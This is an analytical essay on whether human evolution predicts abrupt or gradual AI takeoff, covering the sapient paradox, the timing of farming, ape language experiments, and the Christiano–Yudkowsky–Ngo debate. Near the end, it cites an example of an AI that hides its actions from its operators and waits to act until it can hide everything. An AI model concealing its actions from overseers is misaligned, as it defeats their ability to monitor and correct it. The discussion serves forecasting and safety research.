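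A lineage's eventual achievements don't help locate a discontinuity in its abilities. The lineage that reached the Moon includes the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, the first fish, and the first living cell, so counting eventual achievements as abilities would mean that the first cell already had the ability to reach the Moon.

A group's ability is easier to date than an individual's, but groups usually don't go long without using an ability they have. People who know how to grow wheat, and have seed and suitable land, may choose not to for a few generations, but they are unlikely to ignore a useful technique for 100,000 years. So if the ability to change the world abruptly arrived long before its effects, it was an ability of individual brains.

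### The sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew named this delay the "sapient paradox". In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (Renfrew, 2013), he dated the origin of our species to about 200,000 years ago, though fossils found since then suggest about 300,000. He considered the early signs of a modern mind in Africa meager, such as the shell beads and piece of ochre incised with a grid, about 70,000 years old, from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Apart from the cave art of Ice Age Europe, he saw few radical changes until farming began and villages, towns and cities followed.

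The length of the delay depends on when the human brain became modern. If the first *Homo sapiens* already had a modern brain, farming began nearly 290,000 years later. *The sapient paradox* (Bownds, 2009) quotes a review that puts the gap at well over 50,000 years, roughly the time since the main expansion out of Africa. *Evolution's 'great leap forward'* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) treats the mismatch as a difference between kinds of evidence. We learn about brains from skulls and genes and about culture from artifacts, and brains probably became modern first.

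*The Odyssey of Dental Anxiety*, a review of the history of the fear of dentists, reports that critics think the paradox assumes too simple a relationship between genome, mind and culture. Their complaint is reasonable, because genes don't produce a mind that can read or do long division without years of teaching, so there may never have been a fully modern mind that went unused. It is still unclear why the teaching took so long to accumulate.

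Any explanation also has to account for how the delay ended. *Spread of the cycles*, an article on feedback in human history, says that farming arose independently at least six to ten times, all in the Holocene, the warm period of the last 11,600 years or so. People in the Near East, China and Mexico began farming within a few thousand years of each other, after living apart for much longer. A mutation that made people better at farming could not have spread between them in time. Natural selection could have improved each population separately, but it would be a strange coincidence if they had all become able to farm just as the ice melted.

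### What held farming back?

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, attribute the timing of agriculture to climate. The last ice age was dry over large areas, and the air held less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The weather was also extremely unstable. Greenland ice shows abrupt swings between warm and cold, some lasting only a decade or two. Sediments off the coast of California suggest that water temperatures there varied by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. People who depend on a few crops are vulnerable to such swings, and they need a long time to develop the crops and farming methods.

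Richerson and colleagues note that their hypothesis works only if farming develops at an intermediate speed. It must develop more slowly than the climate swings, or people would have started farming between them. It must also take much less time than the tens of thousands of years that modern humans spent in the ice age, or the climate would not be needed to explain the delay. Evidence from the Near East fits this range. People there were gathering wild seeds, probably the ancestors of wheat and barley, about 11,000 years ago. By 9,000 years ago, people at Jarmo, in what is now Iraq, lived in a permanent farming village and processed their grain with much the same technology as the earlier gatherers.

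Richerson and colleagues argue that farming became compulsory in the long run once the climate allowed it. Communities that got more food from their land grew larger and put pressure on their neighbors, who had to do the same or give way. This could take a very long time, since people in most of western North America were still hunting and gathering when European settlers arrived.

The weakness of the climate hypothesis is that *Homo sapiens* also lived through the previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found no sign that anyone farmed then. That period may have been less stable than the Holocene, but we can't tell from the Greenland record because the ice from that time may have shifted. If the climate was good enough, people lacked something else. They may have been too few or lacked the necessary techniques, or their brains may still have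 differed from ours, since a hundred thousand years is long enough for natural selection to make some difference. The climate hypothesis therefore gives good reason to think that people in the last ice age could have farmed in better conditions, but much weaker reason to think that the first members of our species could have.

Population density could also explain why farming began when it did. *Spread of the cycles* points out that early farming often returned less food for the effort than foraging. But foragers get less from each extra hour of work as the population grows, while early farmers could clear more land. Suppose an hour of foraging yields 2,000 kilocalories where almost nobody lives, and 100 fewer for each additional person per ten square kilometers, while an hour of farming yields a steady 1,200. Farming then yields more than foraging above eight people per ten square kilometers.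 If disease later halves the population from around that level, foraging becomes the better choice again. Some groups did return to foraging.

Richerson and colleagues doubt that crowding determined when farming began. Foragers can multiply so quickly that they must have reached the limits of their land many times during the ice age, and a pressure that was nearly always present can't explain the timing. They think the pace depended on how quickly people invented better ways to get food.

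Crowding need not mean hunger, however, because a better climate can support more people. *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*, an article in Cosmos, reports a study that modeled past populations in every known center of early farming. In each one, conditions were improving and favored higher local population densities when people domesticated their first plants or animals. The model could not determine whether the first farmers lived in comfortable settled communities or in groups on the margins.

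*The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) proposes a different climatic trigger for farming, an increase in seasonality. Where food was plentiful in summer but scarce in winter, people had a reason to settle down and store it. Farming was then a smaller step. The theory also explains why people would accept a worse average diet, as the skeletons of early farmers suggest they did. A somewhat smaller but reliable supply of food is better than plenty for most of the year followed by starvation.

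Missing inventions could have played a part under any of these explanations. Sowing a field isn't worth the trouble until people have tools to harvest and grind the grain and somewhere to store it. *Cultural evolution and population density* compares a network of neighboring groups to an off-site backup for a computer. A group that forgets a technique can get it back from a neighbor through trade or marriage, whereas an isolated group has to reinvent it. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, likewise divide the human rise into two stages. People first evolved the capacity for cumulative culture, over several hundred thousand years, and later formed large, complex societies.

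Climate, population density and missing techniques probably combined to delay farming, and archaeologists don't know how much each contributed. Any one of them would have stopped a band of foragers from farming, even if everyone in it could have learned how.

### An infant from the Stone Age

If a family today adopted a newborn from 40,000 years ago, she would very likely grow up like her classmates, learn to read, and have as good a chance as they do of becoming an engineer, apart from trouble with unfamiliar diseases and perhaps with milk. If a band of Ice Age foragers adopted a newborn from a modern city, the child would learn the skills of the people who raised it, such as making spears and tracking reindeer.

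The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Europeans separated roughly 50,000 years ago, yet people from both groups can learn to program a computer or perform surgery. It is much simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had brains that could learn such things than that the same capacity evolved separately in each group. The same argument may extend further back because the Khoisan diverged early, though genes that later spread between populations make it less secure.

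For an infant from 300,000 years ago, the outcome is much less certain. Skulls from that time held brains of about modern size, but in 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the rounded shape of the modern brain developed gradually and reached its present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows how the change in shape affected thought. Hawks explains in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated* that genetic change sped up as human numbers grew, because larger populations produce more new mutations. This is a reason for caution even about more recent infants.

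People have tried raising chimpanzees like human children. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, alongside their slightly older son, Donald. Over the nine months she lived with them, Gua was at first quicker than Donald to respond to spoken requests, but she never said a word. Donald began to copy her food barks. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, who after years of coaching could say about four words, indistinctly.

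Speech was an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. Allen and Beatrix Gardner therefore taught a chimpanzee named Washoe signs from American Sign Language, and she learned about 130. Her adopted son Loulis learned dozens of signs from her and other chimpanzees. Herbert Terrace tried to repeat the Gardners' success with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. After studying the videotapes, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers, and that Nim's longer sequences of signs added little to the short ones.

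The most impressive results came from Kanzi, a bonobo who learned his first symbols by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues later gave him 660 unusual spoken requests, such as to put one object inside another. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with about 66% for a two-year-old girl. He also learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone and use them to cut a cord to reach food, which nobody has seen wild bonobos do.

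The ape experiments show that behavior in the wild is a poor guide to what a brain can learn. Someone who had only watched bonobos in the forest would not have guessed that one could follow hundreds of English sentences. Researchers who study animal tool use have the related idea of a "latent solution", which is a behavior an animal can work out when the situation calls for it, even if it has never seen another do it. *Resetting the null hypothesis*, by Tennie, Premo and colleagues, applies this idea to early stone tools.

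Good teaching has not taken apes past a certain level. Kanzi never progressed beyond the level of the two-year-old girl tested alongside him, though children soon do. No group of apes has built on what humans taught it over generations. These projects involved only a handful of animals, and their trainers often judged the results, but the findings still make it hard to believe that chimpanzees differ from humans only in lacking teachers and libraries.

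### What counts as an ability to change the world?

The infant and the apes are convincing examples because we can at least imagine watching them learn. For extinct species, we usually have only what they left behind. John Shea, in *The Unstoppable Human Species*, argues that archaeologists are wrong to look for a special quality that appeared with *Homo sapiens*. He attributes human success to a set of survival skills, including spoken language, precise grip and unusually close cooperation. He thinks other hominins had these skills too, but that our ancestors "used them differently and better". He also points out that cognitive differences are hard to measure even among living humans, let alone extinct ones.

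If Shea is right, using an ability mattered more than having it. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but died out about 40,000 years ago, long before the stable climate of the Holocene. Had they survived into it, they might or might not have started farming. A theory that attributes the latent ability to build cities to *Homo sapiens* but not to Neanderthals, because Neanderthals built none, is about using the ability rather than having it.

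The claim also needs a stricter definition of "able to change the world abruptly", because almost any species qualifies if conditions are as good as they were for Australia's rabbits. Darwin calculated that one pair of elephants, the slowest breeders he knew of, could have nearly 19 million living descendants after about 750 years. Nobody considers the arrival of elephants a potential takeoff, because elephants can't create the conditions for such growth.

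Humans can create many of the conditions they need, for example by clearing forests, digging canals and sewing winter clothes. Other mammals mostly had to wait for natural selection to adapt them to each new place. To estimate how unusual this makes humans, the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared the ranges of nearly 6,000 mammal species with the age, number of species and variety of body sizes in their lineages. Scientific American reports that, by this measure, humans spread as far in a few hundred thousand years as other mammals would have in tens of millions.

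So the relevant ability is the ability to improve one's own conditions repeatedly, and people built it up over time. A band of foragers 100,000 years ago could use sewing or fire to make life slightly better, but it could not dig an irrigation canal because it had no crops to water, and it had no crops because nobody had spent centuries selecting the seeds. It is misleading to say that these people could already transform the planet if doing so depended on several thousand generations of discoveries that nobody had yet made. The adopted infant learns at school what her parents could have learned only by waiting for their descendants to discover it.

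### How much warning do effects give?

Some people care most about latent ability because measures like population and output can miss important changes. Someone who looked only at population in 10,000 BC would have seen about four million foragers and had no reason to expect cities. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives a later example. In 1700, world output seemed to be on the same path it had followed since antiquity, but European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Output did not rise steeply until the nineteenth century, so a forecaster who relied on it would have missed this shift in power.

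A reader replied that European output already looked extraordinary by 1700, though he was unsure of the figures. If so, the regional data contained a warning that didn't show up in the world total. Either way, Europeans were visibly conquering colonies, with ships and guns that anyone could inspect. The example is a good reason to watch more than one kind of effect, but it doesn't show that forecasters can detect an ability before anyone uses it.

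Observers can sometimes detect an unused ability if they create the right conditions for a test. Researchers did this with the bonobo Kanzi by exposing him to language for years. But testing what a Stone Age infant could learn requires a modern school, so an Ice Age observer would already have needed most of the knowledge whose consequences were in question. AI developers have an advantage because they can give a system human tools and writings now and see what it does with them. They still can't test how a system would perform with discoveries that nobody has made.

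Forecasters who watch for ability will also raise false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a takeoff when *Homo sapiens* first appeared would have waited almost 290,000 years for the first farms, and would presumably also have predicted one for the Neanderthals.

For at least 40,000 years before anyone farmed, people were very probably born with brains that could have learned almost anything people know today. The effects of an ability can therefore appear long after the ability does, so slow population growth doesn't prove that human brains improved slowly.

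Renfrew's paradox is evidence that people waited a long time to use an ability they already had. That wait is compatible with both a sudden mutation and a slow improvement. Suppose the capacity to learn had risen by a tiny amount in every generation for two million years, and had been good enough for farming by 60,000 years ago. The ice age would still have delayed the first farms until the Holocene, and archaeologists would find the same long gap.

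## Did evolution select for what made humans powerful?

An infant from 40,000 years ago could probably have learned to read. None of her ancestors could read, so evolution could not have selected them for it. Sterelny and Griffiths compare the invention of reading to that of computers in *Sex and Death* (1999). Computer use spread without any new genes, and not because users had more children than other people. Reading and using computers almost certainly rely on general mental abilities much older than books.

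Technology and science may be side effects of the same kind. If so, humans might have risen rapidly because natural selection began to favor different traits. AI developers have wanted capable systems from the start, so they would then have less reason to expect a similar jump. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contains this reply to the argument from human evolution.

### A trait that starts to pay late

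Selection pressure on a trait is how much the trait raises or lowers the number of surviving offspring in a given environment. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it finds ripe fruit and keeps useful allies, but it would gain almost nothing from being good at metalworking. Christiano thinks the skills chimpanzees need overlap a little with the skills that made humans powerful, and that humans evolved only because of this overlap. But since the overlap is small, there could be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology or culture, and natural selection could leave them unused for a very long time.

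Selection pressures can also change quickly. Once learning from others becomes advantageous, so do changes that improve this ability, even if they were available all along. Selection can then spread these changes one after another, and the ability improves far faster than before.

Suppose the highest level an animal could reach in any skill, given the rest of its body and brain, rises by one point every 100,000 years. Climbing always helps the animal survive and reproduce, so selection keeps that skill at the highest possible level. Inventing helps only in the last 100,000 years, and selection then quickly raises it to the same level.

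| Years since the start | Climbing | Inventing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 2,000,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 2,900,000 | 39 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 40 | 40 |

In the final step, climbing gains one point and inventing gains 39. If a breeder had selected these animals for inventiveness from the beginning, inventing would have risen as gradually as climbing. Someone who saw only the inventing scores might instead conclude that a small change in the brain had an enormous effect. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the breeder because they want useful systems at every stage. He expects them to adopt simple improvements as they find them, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than human power did.

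Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the point with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for his research on general relativity. Because he has used a lot of mathematics in his years of physics, he learns algebra much faster than a beginner would. His ability in algebra jumps without a similar jump in physics. This would not have happened if he had studied algebra first. Shah thinks it would be odd to call the late start on algebra an oversight in the physicist's education, since the physicist was trying to learn physics.

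Christiano gives two reasons why evolution doesn't select for the ability to take over the world, even though it selects for reproductive success and taking over the world is an extremely good way to reproduce. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual barely benefits from passing its knowledge to the next generation, even if the group benefits enormously.

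### Ngo's two questions

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo put the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, though he found it very hard to give either question a precise meaning. He later explained that he counted a change as simple if perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early culture could produce it.

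To answer the question about animals, Ngo asked why no other species has advanced culture. Chimpanzees have pretty good memories and social skills, but they lack language and do little teaching. Parrots can pronounce words and still have nothing resembling a simple language. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

- **Culture isn't very useful to them (40%).** An animal that copies badly gains little from having more to copy, so the value of culture could rise steeply as copying becomes more accurate. Culture might also become more useful in larger groups.
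- **Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favor it (45%).** The first animal with a better gift for language has nobody to talk to. Speakers can also lie, and listeners who learn something useful may never return the favor.
- **Cultural skills are too complex for them to acquire (15%).** A human infant's ability to learn a language looks very sophisticated, and it may build on general abilities that took a long time to evolve.

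Only the explanation about selection supports Christiano, and Ngo had doubts about it. Chimpanzees and other animals help each other, and such behavior can start among relatives and spread from there. Kevin Laland has suggested that language began that way. If selection could produce altruism despite the same obstacles, it is hard to see why it didn't produce a little more culture. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest figure because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection, which is only 100 or 200 chimpanzee generations.

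The other two explanations, with a combined 55%, would support a fast takeoff. If culture becomes useful only when a species is already clever, developers who aim at usefulness from the start could still see it rise steeply. If cultural skills need complex foundations, developers might add those skills quickly once the foundations exist.

Scholars of human evolution have not settled this either. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a family of "individual cognition" accounts, in which humans have more complex cultures mainly because individual humans evolved greater intelligence. If these accounts are right, breeding chimpanzees to imitate each other might not achieve much.

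### What could AI developers overlook?

Ngo was more pessimistic about human foresight. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, AI researchers dismissed neural networks, which now dominate the field. He also doubted that anyone would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example. AI researchers have humans as an example, but he thought they had learned little from it about how intelligence works.

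Christiano could answer that neglected ideas seldom cause sudden jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also says the base rate of large technological discontinuities appears to be low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Ngo thought AI might be an exception because training works out most of the details of a modern system, while people contribute mainly at a high level.

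This means computing power matters as well as ideas. More computing power might substitute for ideas, in which case its steady growth would keep progress smooth even if discoveries came irregularly. But a new idea might instead make extra computing power more effective. Suppose a system's performance grows as computing power to the power 0.3, and a new idea raises the exponent to 0.5. If researchers find the idea when they have 1,000 units of computing power, performance rises about fourfold. If they find it at a million units, performance rises about sixteenfold. The jump is therefore larger if researchers overlook the idea for longer while computing power grows. Ngo's best guess in 2020 was that AI had been moving towards the second case, as researchers relied less on knowledge built in by hand.

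Ngo also gave a reason to expect smooth progress. People can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system can be valuable even if it does only part of a job. An animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. An ape that could design a plow but couldn't find food would starve, whereas a company could sell an AI that designed plows well and did other things badly.

### Does that leave 85% against Christiano?

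A commenter thought Ngo's own figures should have moved him further towards very fast takeoff than the small shift he reported. On the commenter's reading, Christiano's reply succeeds only if the answer to both questions is yes. By Ngo's figures, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, which leaves an 85% chance that the reply fails.

The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent, but Ngo thought the questions were closely related. Depending on how they are related, his figures are compatible with anything from 70% to 100% against Christiano. Ngo was cautious mainly because he was assessing an objection to an argument about a comparison, several steps removed from the question of takeoff. At each step he became less confident that the dispute was about the right thing, and he had left out most other considerations. His caution seems right, because even if Christiano's reply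 fails, the original argument can fail for another reason, for instance because AI training already includes most of what humans gained from culture.

Shah's more basic complaint was that the questions miss Christiano's point. He thought it obvious that simple changes could greatly improve a chimpanzee's capacity for culture, and asked how else humans could have evolved. He also thought it didn't matter much how well people search for improvements. Even if they were as poor at it as evolution, he would expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. To him, the important difference was that AI developers will be selecting for culture, while evolution was not.

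Ngo replied that culture eventually helps reproduction a great deal, so saying that evolution wasn't selecting for culture is roughly equivalent to saying that it was selecting for reproduction badly. Shah then asked whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it slightly more culture would have more children. Their disagreement depends heavily on the answer. If such a monkey would have more children, natural selection has favored culture all along, and something else must explain why monkeys have so little. If it wouldn't, humans' rise to power could have been abrupt even though nothing about minds makes a sudden jump likely.

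Ngo had proposed a similar test, in which somebody breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization until they build one. He leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expected it to be much smoother, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a different reason why chimpanzees are of so little use for engineering. He thinks they aren't general enough. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection would not have trained an animal in each separately. It selected humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear plants too.

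Yudkowsky agrees that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, but he draws the opposite lesson. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a small addition to a brain that had evolved to solve a chimpanzee's problems must have let it solve a vast number of new ones. In the space of possible minds, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". A small change could have this effect whatever evolution was selecting for.

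The argument's weak point is the word "small", because human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about 35 million single letters. Most of those differences probably do nothing, but nobody knows how many affect the brain or how many are needed for human generality. If many are needed, the human case doesn't show that any one of them had a large effect.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested a comparison that involves less evolutionary distance, between average people and the mathematician John von Neumann. Average people have brains about as large as his but are much worse at creating technology. Christiano thought his argument still applied to this comparison but was weaker, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than it ever did in chimpanzees.

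Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. In his view, Christiano noted that evolution and AI development have different targets, set aside the one known case of a mind becoming general, and returned to the assumption that progress is smooth. Christiano had argued that if a shift in selection pressure could have produced the gap between humans and chimpanzees without a threshold in intelligence, the gap is only modest evidence for one.

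Suppose that before considering human evolution, somebody puts the odds of such a threshold at 1 to 9. Suppose also that without one, a shift in selection would have had a 1 in 4 chance of producing the gap. Seeing the gap can then multiply the odds by at most four, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the chance was only 1 in 20, the odds could rise to 20 to 9, or about 69%. Yudkowsky answered that theories made to explain away inconvenient evidence often don't have very high prior probabilities.

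But this explanation is not far-fetched, because selection pressures do shift abruptly in nature. Ngo mentions invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which a feature, such as a long tail, and the preference for it drive each other to extremes. He thinks both are better described as a change in what evolution favors than as a species rapidly becoming fitter in the same environment. These examples don't show that culture followed the same course, but they make a probability as low as 1 in 20 seem hard to defend.

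Yudkowsky conceded that we should expect generality to develop at least somewhat differently when people aim for it, and he found it very plausible that AI would become general while still much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He denied that this makes a takeoff gradual, because developers could give the first general system 100 times as much computing power, whereas no ape could grow a brain 100 times as large. The system might also have narrow abilities, such as writing software, that primates lacked when they first became capable of deep thought.

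Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it improved AI about as fast as they did. He compared this to culture overtaking biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history that had happened. Christiano couldn't give a date, and the archaeological record doesn't show one.

### Less effort, or a smaller jump?

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, thought Christiano's observation about evolution could make advanced AI more alarming. In an interview, Christiano had said that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably do those jobs much better than humans. Bensinger said that if evolution has put little effort into such abilities, AI may need less than people expect and may arrive sooner. Developers who wait for a system that resembles a human in every respect could be looking for the wrong sign.

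He acknowledged that this leaves open whether the improvements will come as a few large breakthroughs or many small ones. Sammy Martin, who has also written about takeoff, replied that Christiano's argument was meant to leave this open. If evolution was barely selecting for general intelligence, we can learn little from its history about how AI will develop. That removes one piece of evidence for a jump without adding another. Christiano then needs a separate argument for expecting smooth progress, which he bases on how other technologies have developed.

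*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* still finds weak evidence for a jump in the evolutionary record. Its author, tristanm, compares evolution to a walker taking short steps on a hilly landscape, where height stands for ability. If the walker gains height very quickly, there must be a cliff somewhere, and someone looking for the steepest way up is more likely to find it than someone who isn't. A reader replied that evolution had wandered almost at random with respect to intelligence until quite recently, so steady progress up an ordinary slope could have looked sudden after the long delay.

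The reply is plausible, but it depends on when evolution began selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. Hominin brains had been growing for millions of years before anyone farmed, and brains use a lot of energy, so selection must have favored something they did. If that was general intelligence, selection for it began long before farming. If it was something narrower, such as keeping track of rivals, the ability to invent may not have improved fitness until much later.

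### Do developers select for the ability that matters?

Christiano's argument depends on AI developers aiming at the right thing, and tristanm doubts that they do. Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so researchers optimize for narrower substitutes, such as performance in a game. Ngo has a similar worry, which he calls "capabilities misspecification", that developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want in training. They might instead optimize for tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills generalize, as happened with GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict text. A general ability could then arrive suddenly, as it may have in humans.

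However, AI systems also undergo selection outside training. Companies decide which models to keep and improve, and customers decide which to pay for. A model that predicts text superbly but is useless will lose to a more useful rival. Christiano accepts that individual systems often develop abruptly during training and claims only that the field as a whole does not. Commercial competition makes this claim stronger for AI than for a small academic subject, because so many people gain from noticing a neglected improvement.

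But customers pay for what is useful now. In the same essay, Christiano wrote that he thought developers could already build "universal" AI systems, which could learn on their own, given enough time, to do almost anything. He thought they hadn't built them because such systems would be very slow and universality wasn't important to performance. By his own reasoning, an ability that nobody selects for because it isn't yet profitable could later improve suddenly.

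Christiano can still argue that if universality arrived suddenly, usefulness would only start to grow faster. Suppose the best specialized systems are worth 100 and improve by 10% a year, while a universal design is worth 25 and doubles every year. After two years the figures are 121 and 100, and after three they are 133 and 200. Developers switch in the third year, so universality goes from absent to standard within a year. The best system available improves by 65% that year instead of 10%, which puts it about four years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity.

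The example works only if somebody keeps improving the universal design while it is still worse than the alternatives. If nobody does, and a laboratory eventually builds a version worth 1,000 on its first attempt, usefulness jumps too. Investors and researchers can back a design because it may become useful later, which natural selection can't do, but they sometimes abandon the right idea for years, as they did with neural networks.

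Christiano's argument also doesn't show that abilities will improve smoothly when developers aren't trying to produce them. He says that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimizing them. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that conceals its actions from its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. Hardly any developer wants a system to be good at deceiving its operators, so this ability might not improve smoothly even if usefulness does.

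Some of the disagreement can be tested. Biologists could check whether wild primates that learn more from others raise more surviving offspring, which is close to what Shah asked about monkeys. A clear benefit would count against Christiano, because it would mean selection had favored culture without producing much of it. AI researchers could apply recent ideas to hardware from five or ten years earlier. If a simple change would have made the systems of that time far more useful, developers overlooked it, and Ngo's doubts about human foresight would look justified. Researchers could also compare abilities that developers trained for with abilities that appeared as side effects in the same series of models. If Christiano is right, the side effects should show more sudden jumps. If the abilities developers worked hardest on jump just as often, the fact that natural selection had a different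 target can't explain why human evolution was abrupt.

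## Is evolution a fair comparison for AI development?

Animals have existed for about 600 million years, and the human lineage has been separate from the chimpanzees' for the last 6.5 million, or roughly 1% of that time. People who call the human rise sudden usually have a proportion like this in mind. To forecast from it, they have to decide what in AI development corresponds to the 600 million years.

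### Converting evolutionary time

The simplest way to convert evolutionary time to AI development time is to keep the proportions the same. If AI research began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, it is about 70 years old, and the matching share is about nine months. One could also start with *Homo sapiens* or with farming, or use computing power instead of time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so one could estimate how long AI developers need to make a model three times as large.

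| Human quantity | Conversion | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million years since the split from chimpanzees | 600 million years of animals = 70 years of AI research | 9 months |
| 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 600 million years of animals = 70 years of AI research | 13 days |
| 12,000 years of farming | 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* = 70 years of AI research | 2.8 years |
| Threefold gap in neurons | Fivefold growth in computing a year, with computing proportional to model size | 8 months |
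| Threefold gap in neurons | Fivefold growth in computing a year, with computing proportional to the square of model size | 16 months |

The last two rows differ because a larger model may or may not need more training data. A model three times as large takes three times as much computing to train on the same data, or nine times as much if the data grow in proportion to the model's size.

The longest answer is about 80 times the shortest. The time conversions also depend on when AI research began. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, the nine-month figure falls to eight weeks. If a takeoff began in 2096, when AI research will be 140 years old, the figure would rise to 18 months, though nothing about AI would explain why it should take twice as long.

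Keeping the proportions also treats every year of AI research as equal. If all the computing used for training had grown fivefold a year, four-fifths of it would have happened in the last 12 months, and the last 1% or so in under three days. Measuring evolution by brain activity instead of years makes the answer even shorter. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons between them, mostly in insects and other small creatures, and that all the humans alive before farming had fewer than 10^18. Hominins would then account for about a billionth of the brain activity of the last 600 million years, which is equivalent to about two seconds out of 70 years of AI research.

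Converting between two timescales is only useful if the same process sets the pace of both. Geneticists compare fruit flies with elephants by counting generations, because natural selection works through births and deaths in both species. Nobody has found a similar unit for evolution and AI research. The speed of evolution depends on how often useful mutations appear and how long animals take to mature, while the speed of AI research depends on access to chips and money and on how long experiments take.

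Computing power is arguably the best shared unit for comparing evolution with AI development, since larger networks can generally do more, whether they consist of neurons or software. Christiano has described a progression from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, in which each step has roughly ten times as much computing power as the last. If the computing power used for AI grew fivefold a year, AI would move up a step about every 17 months.

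But the number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. An African elephant has about 250 billion, nearly three times as many as a human. It is also unclear what an AI on a given step could do. Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, define dog-level AI as a network that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced a dog's brain. They pointed out that such a network could be superhuman at many other things, so even if we correctly predicted when dog-level AI would arrive, we might still know little about its effects.

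### What plays the part of evolution?

The conversions based on 70 years assume that AI research as a whole corresponds to evolution. Many people instead compare evolution to a single training run. Byrnes separates the two comparisons in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, starting with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes the screen as input and outputs moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. The outer algorithm is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Evolution has a similar structure, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one.

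AI development has at least three layers, however, because people also write the outer algorithm. The comparison with evolution can therefore start at either of two places:

| Human history | If training plays the part of evolution | If research plays the part of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' search for better designs |
| The brain a person is born with | The trained model | The untrained model and its learning code |
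| Learning during a lifetime | What the model works out while in use | The training run |

The two versions predict jumps at different points. If training corresponds to evolution, a model could become far more capable partway through a run, before anyone had tested it. In a 100-day run, the 6.5 million years since humans and chimpanzees split would proportionally correspond to 26 hours. If research corresponds to evolution, the jump would come between one model and the next, and developers could at least test the new model before releasing it.

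The choice also matters for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In a report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation of evolution at about 10^41 operations and that of one human's learning, from birth to adulthood, at about 10^24. If the computation used in training grew fivefold a year, developers would need about 24 years to get from the smaller figure to the larger. The largest training runs had reached 10^24 operations by the end of 2021. Cotra considered the smaller figure an unlikely estimate of what human-level AI would need, and gave the larger one 10% of the weight in her forecast.

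Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a human lifetime to the training run. Evolution's only counterpart is then the engineers, and he remarks, "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" He expects human-level AI to be a learning algorithm, and argues that people have always designed those themselves. Automated search is good at producing programs that need little compute to run but are horribly complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, work by fairly simple principles that people can discover, and they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so trying out millions of them would take a great deal of compute.

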